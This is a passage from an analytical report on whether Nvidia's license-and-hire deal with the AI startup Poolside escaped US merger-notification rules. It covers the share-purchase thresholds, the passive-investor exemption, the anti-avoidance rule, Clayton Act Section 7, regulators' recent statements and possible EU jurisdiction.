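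HSF Kramer also accepted that a license can be non-exclusive in name only, for instance if the licensor dissolves after granting it. Poolside has not dissolved, and it has its founders and $1 billion in new money. But if the contract barred Poolside from licensing to other chipmakers and cloud companies, and Poolside stopped using the Model Factory itself, Nvidia might end up as the only user. Poolside's loss of engineers is a weaker argument for exclusivity, because it makes a license less valuable to other companies, as the March U.S. Senate letter argued about Groq, but gives Nvidia no legal right to exclude those companies.

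### The job offers

Hiring people does not count as acquiring anything under the notification rules, even when they are the most important people in the company, because a company does not own its employees. Poolside had contracts with its engineers, and Nvidia offered them new ones.

In the office's view, a non-exclusive license and 109 job offers do not count as assets, even together. This is the main reason license-and-hire deals escape notification. British law leads to a different result because it covers "enterprises", and the British regulator could treat Inflection's team as one.

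### The $1 billion of shares

A purchase of voting shares can require notification once the buyer's holding is worth more than $133.9 million, the threshold for 2026. The FTC adjusts this threshold every year from the $50 million set in the statute. For holdings worth up to $535.5 million, whether notification is required also depends on the size of the two companies. Nvidia's $1 billion purchase is above both amounts.

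Nvidia would still not have to file if it qualified for the passive-investor exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption Rules*. To qualify, a buyer must end up with no more than 10% of the voting shares and buy them "solely for the purpose of investment".

The 10% limit includes shares the buyer already owns. At the reported valuation, the new shares come to about 7.7% of Poolside, so Nvidia stays within the limit only if it owned at most 2.5% beforehand. A stake of that size would have cost $75 million in the October 2024 round. The amount Nvidia invested in that round is not public. If it also invested the $500 million it discussed in 2025, that alone would have bought about 4%, and Nvidia would now be over the limit.

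Nvidia would also have trouble showing that it is a passive investor. To qualify for the exemption, a buyer must have no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC's original 1978 explanation of the rules lists competing with the company as one sign that a buyer is not passive. Nvidia's Nemotron models compete with Poolside's Laguna, and Nvidia is also Poolside's supplier and licensee. A Poolside board seat would make the exemption even harder to claim, but the reports do not mention one.

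Nvidia has filed for a smaller stake than this, its $5 billion purchase of about 4% of the chipmaker Intel. The FTC announced in December 2025 that the purchase had cleared review. In 2016, the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a government case alleging that it had relied on the exemption while trying to influence two companies.

Nvidia could have avoided a filing if it took nonvoting shares that it could later convert into voting shares, because the act would then apply only at conversion. The reports do not describe the type of share, but startup investors usually get preferred shares with votes. The act applies to those as soon as they are acquired, so Nvidia probably had to file.

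The lack of a known filing is weak evidence that Nvidia did not file, because the law requires the agencies to keep filings confidential. They publish a notice when they end the waiting period early, as they did for Intel, but the reports on Poolside do not mention one.

A filing for the share purchase would not have delayed the rest of the deal. 杨 relayed Bloomberg's report that the license and the investment were separate arrangements, so Nvidia could have started using the software and hiring engineers while the share purchase was on hold. But the filing would have given the agencies early notice that Nvidia was dealing with Poolside. They had no such notice of the Groq deal, in which Nvidia bought no shares.

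### The rule against avoidance

Companies can't escape notification just by restructuring a purchase. Under the federal notification rules (16 CFR 801.90), the agencies disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file and look at the substance of the deal to decide whether the companies must file.

LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance* reproduces the rule's official examples. In one, a company wants to buy a chain of 20 hardware stores for more than $50 million, the reporting threshold. The two sides sign five contracts for $12 million each and close them on successive days. Each contract is too small to report, but the agencies would treat them as a single $60 million purchase.

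The government has used the rule only occasionally. HSF Kramer described these cases, among others:

| Case | Device | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, 1988 | An investment bank bought shares that Trump could later take over | $750,000 |
| Beazer, 1992 | A partnership with two financial institutions bought shares in Beazer's target, Koppers | $760,000 |
| Canon and Toshiba, 2019 | A new company held the voting shares of Toshiba's medical business while Canon paid for options on them | $2.5 million each |

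All of these defendants settled, so no judge had to decide which deals the rule covers. To use it against Nvidia, the government would have to prove both that Nvidia chose the structure to avoid filing and that the transaction was, in substance, a deal the act covers.

**Purpose.** After the Canon case, FTC staff explained that they identify the benefit that led the companies to choose a structure, then ask whether that benefit came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed the money before its fiscal year ended, which left no time for a review. The staff accepted that this might be a legitimate aim, but still considered the structure avoidance because Toshiba could get the money in time only by delaying the filing.

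Speed is the best business reason for Nvidia to license from Poolside instead of buying it, but under the staff's approach, wanting to skip the wait for a review is evidence of avoidance, not a defense. Some of the time saved may have been unrelated to a review, since a full purchase also takes longer to negotiate.

Two other explanations would help Nvidia more, and neither depends on the filing. Poolside's founders wanted to keep their company, and buying all of it at Nvidia's own valuation would have cost about $18 billion. The FTC staff used tax as their example of an unrelated benefit, but it is a less convincing explanation here because Poolside's extra tax could cancel out any savings for Nvidia.

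The staff's approach is also open to challenge. When the FTC adopted the rule, it wrote that reasons other than avoidance would be of "obvious relevance". A court might give that statement more weight than a later article by staff. Either way, the government would need Nvidia's emails, board papers and legal advice from before the deal, especially any that compare a license with a purchase.

Proof that Nvidia meant to avoid a merger review would not be enough to show that it broke the rules. The FTC staff gave the example of an investor who keeps a stock purchase just below the threshold to avoid a review. The investor has broken no rule, because the purchase really is below the threshold. Nvidia could similarly argue that it really did take only a non-exclusive license and hire people.

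In the Canon case, the government could show that Canon had paid for the whole business. Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options. The new company paid $900 for all the voting shares and would later give up its ownership for a fixed fee, so it had nothing to gain or lose from the medical business. Poolside's shareholders can gain or lose from its business because they still own the company, which Nvidia valued at $12 billion.

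HSF Kramer concluded that license-and-hire deals generally lack the features of the earlier cases, such as a hidden agent or a later step that completes the purchase. The firm advises companies on mergers, so it has an interest in reading merger law narrowly, but the differences it identified are real.

The planned payout to Poolside's shareholders is the feature most like a purchase. In November 2025 the FTC objected to a plan by the drugmaker Novo Nordisk to pay $6 billion up front for stock in Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs. Metsera's shareholders would have received the cash before the companies filed for merger review. But Novo would have taken control later, while Nvidia has no known right to buy the rest of Poolside. If the contract includes such an option, the government's case would be much stronger.

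On the public evidence, the government might well prove that the deal was meant to avoid a merger filing, but it would probably fail to prove that the deal was in substance an acquisition. Even if the government won, the penalty would be small for Nvidia. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day, a year-long violation would cost $19 million, or about 0.3% of the license fee.

### The Clayton Act without a filing

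Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, bans acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. It applies whether or not the deal had to be reported to the antitrust agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* noted that the agencies can challenge a completed deal but rarely do.

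The word "assets" may also cover more in Section 7 than in the notification rules. In 1960 a federal court in New York held that Columbia Pictures had acquired assets under Section 7 when it licensed another studio's old films for television. That license was exclusive, and the government lost the case because it had not shown harm to competition. In March 2026 a senior FTC official said that reverse acquihires clearly involve acquiring assets under antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). This need not contradict the notification office if the official meant Section 7. Section 7 covers Nvidia's new shares in Poolside in any case.

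The government would then have to show harm in a particular market, which may be harder than showing that the deal was an acquisition. Poolside was a small competitor in coding models overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers had better models than Laguna, and customers could switch to them.

A narrower market definition would strengthen the government's case. Many of Poolside's customers were defense contractors and agencies that could not send code to an outside server and would be reluctant to run a Chinese model. Their main alternative was an American open-weight model, which both Nvidia and Poolside made. If Poolside stops developing Laguna, these customers lose one of fairly few suppliers. Nvidia could answer that Google also publishes open models, that Nemotron is free, and that Poolside's engineers will improve it. It could add that Poolside had lost its cluster and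 might have fallen behind without the deal, though Laguna S 2.1 suggests that Poolside was still improving.

The government could also argue that the deal protects Nvidia's position in chips. That seems harder to prove than it would be for Groq, because Poolside made no chips and trained its models on Nvidia's.

If the government won, it would have few good remedies. A court could order Nvidia to sell its shares or cancel any limits on Poolside's right to license the Model Factory, but neither order would give Poolside back its team.

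### What the agencies have said and done

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could entrench the largest firms. By May 2025, the Justice Department was investigating whether Google had arranged its license-and-hire deal with the chatbot company Character.AI to avoid merger review. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) cited the warning and the investigation in a February 4 letter to the two agencies.

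The three senators called the deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They discussed Nvidia's deal with Groq and five deals by other companies: Microsoft with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, Google with Character.AI and with Windsurf, and Meta with Scale AI, which labels training data. The FTC had opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, but none is known to have led to a lawsuit.

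Scale AI was the senators' best evidence of harm. Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. Google, then Scale's largest customer, cut ties because it saw Scale as part of a competitor, and within weeks Scale laid off 200 employees. Poolside could have a similar problem if it tries to license the Model Factory to another chipmaker, because that chipmaker would be paying a company partly owned by Nvidia. But Nvidia's stake is probably much smaller than Meta's, and Poolside kept its chief executives.

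The senators wrote six months before the Poolside deal, and officials had already begun to criticize such deals. In January, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson signaled that the agency would look at them more closely, but said no single rule could determine when hiring becomes a reportable acquisition, according to Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. In March, Godoy reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered conduct that seemed aimed at avoiding review "more of a red flag". Eight days later, the FTC's top antitrust official said reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

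On March 25, the FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) described deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were evaluating whether to change the notification rules to cover acquihires, reverse acquihires and some non-exclusive licenses. They were also considering a narrower exemption for passive investors, which would not apply to a buyer that used its shares to influence prices, quality or output.

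The agencies asked the public whether the current rules adequately cover license-and-hire deals. Nvidia's lawyers could argue that the agencies would have had little reason to ask if the rules clearly covered such deals. The agencies could reply that they wanted to make an existing duty clearer.

Any new rule will probably come too late to cover the Poolside deal. Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) said the FTC was still considering one in August, the month of the deal. The FTC had told a court that it aimed to publish any proposal by the end of 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A proposal needs a further round of comments before it can take effect, and a new filing duty would normally cover only later deals.

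Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of September 9 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Two people told the Times about the inquiry. The department had opened it soon after the deal was announced in December 2025 and had since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal.

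If the department decides that Nvidia broke the avoidance rule with Groq, it would have an obvious reason to look at Poolside next. Groq is the easier case for the government because it lost its chief executive and made a product that competed with Nvidia's main business. If the department drops the Groq case, it is unlikely to bring one over Poolside's license.

A new head of the antitrust division may make that decision. President Trump announced in June that he would nominate Adam Candeub, then the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

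### Whether such deals should need a review

An Nvidia spokesperson defended the Groq deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this "does not really answer" whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid scrutiny. Stanciuc thought the government would still struggle, because antitrust law generally looks for a change of control and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control.

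Defenders of these deals rightly point out that engineers can change jobs when they like and that competition for them raises their pay. If Nvidia had recruited 109 people from Poolside one at a time, hardly anyone would have called it a merger. But Nvidia would then have had no license to the software they knew, and Poolside might have sued. Critics object to the combination, in which a much larger company pays a startup billions of dollars to cooperate while recruiting its team.

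Speed is also a benefit, but most reviews are short. The agencies extend the usual 30-day wait only for deals that worry them. A month's delay would have been tolerable for a deal of this size, but Nvidia's greater risk was a demand for more documents, which can add many months.

Poolside's freedom to license the Model Factory to others also has some value, but how much depends on contract terms and staff numbers that outsiders don't have. A review would have given the agencies both. This seems the best argument for requiring notification, because it doesn't assume the deal was harmful.

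A rule covering deals like Poolside's would be hard to write. The law firm Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) warned that acquihires and non-exclusive licenses are difficult to define without catching many ordinary deals. Companies routinely license software and hire from one another. The agencies could require a filing only when a buyer pays a startup more than $133.9 million for a license and offers jobs to at least half of its technical staff. That would have covered Poolside and Inflection but probably not Windsurf, where Google hired about one employee in six. Lawyers would also soon design deals that avoided the filing by offering jobs to just under half of the technical staff.

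CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, acknowledged a need for clearer rules on these deals but stressed predictability and legal certainty. It also wanted the agencies to identify competitive problems their existing powers cannot address before adding any requirements. According to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update*, a group of state attorneys general wants companies to disclose more about acquihires at the start of a review. The added disclosure would help only with deals that companies already have to report.

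### Poolside's Paris office

EU merger law depends mainly on sales, so Poolside's Paris office does not by itself give European authorities jurisdiction. At least two of the companies in a deal must each have more than €250 million in annual EU sales, or more than €100 million under an alternative test, and Poolside very probably had less. The European Commission would also have to treat the deal as a merger, as it did with Microsoft and Inflection. A country with power to review smaller deals could still refer this one to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai. The Commission approved that purchase, though Nvidia challenged the referral in court. France might also examine the deal as an abuse of a dominant position, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national authorities can do this with unreported mergers. For any of these routes, Poolside's European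 customers and the number of Paris engineers who received offers would matter more than the office, and neither is public. No European authority is known to have opened a case.
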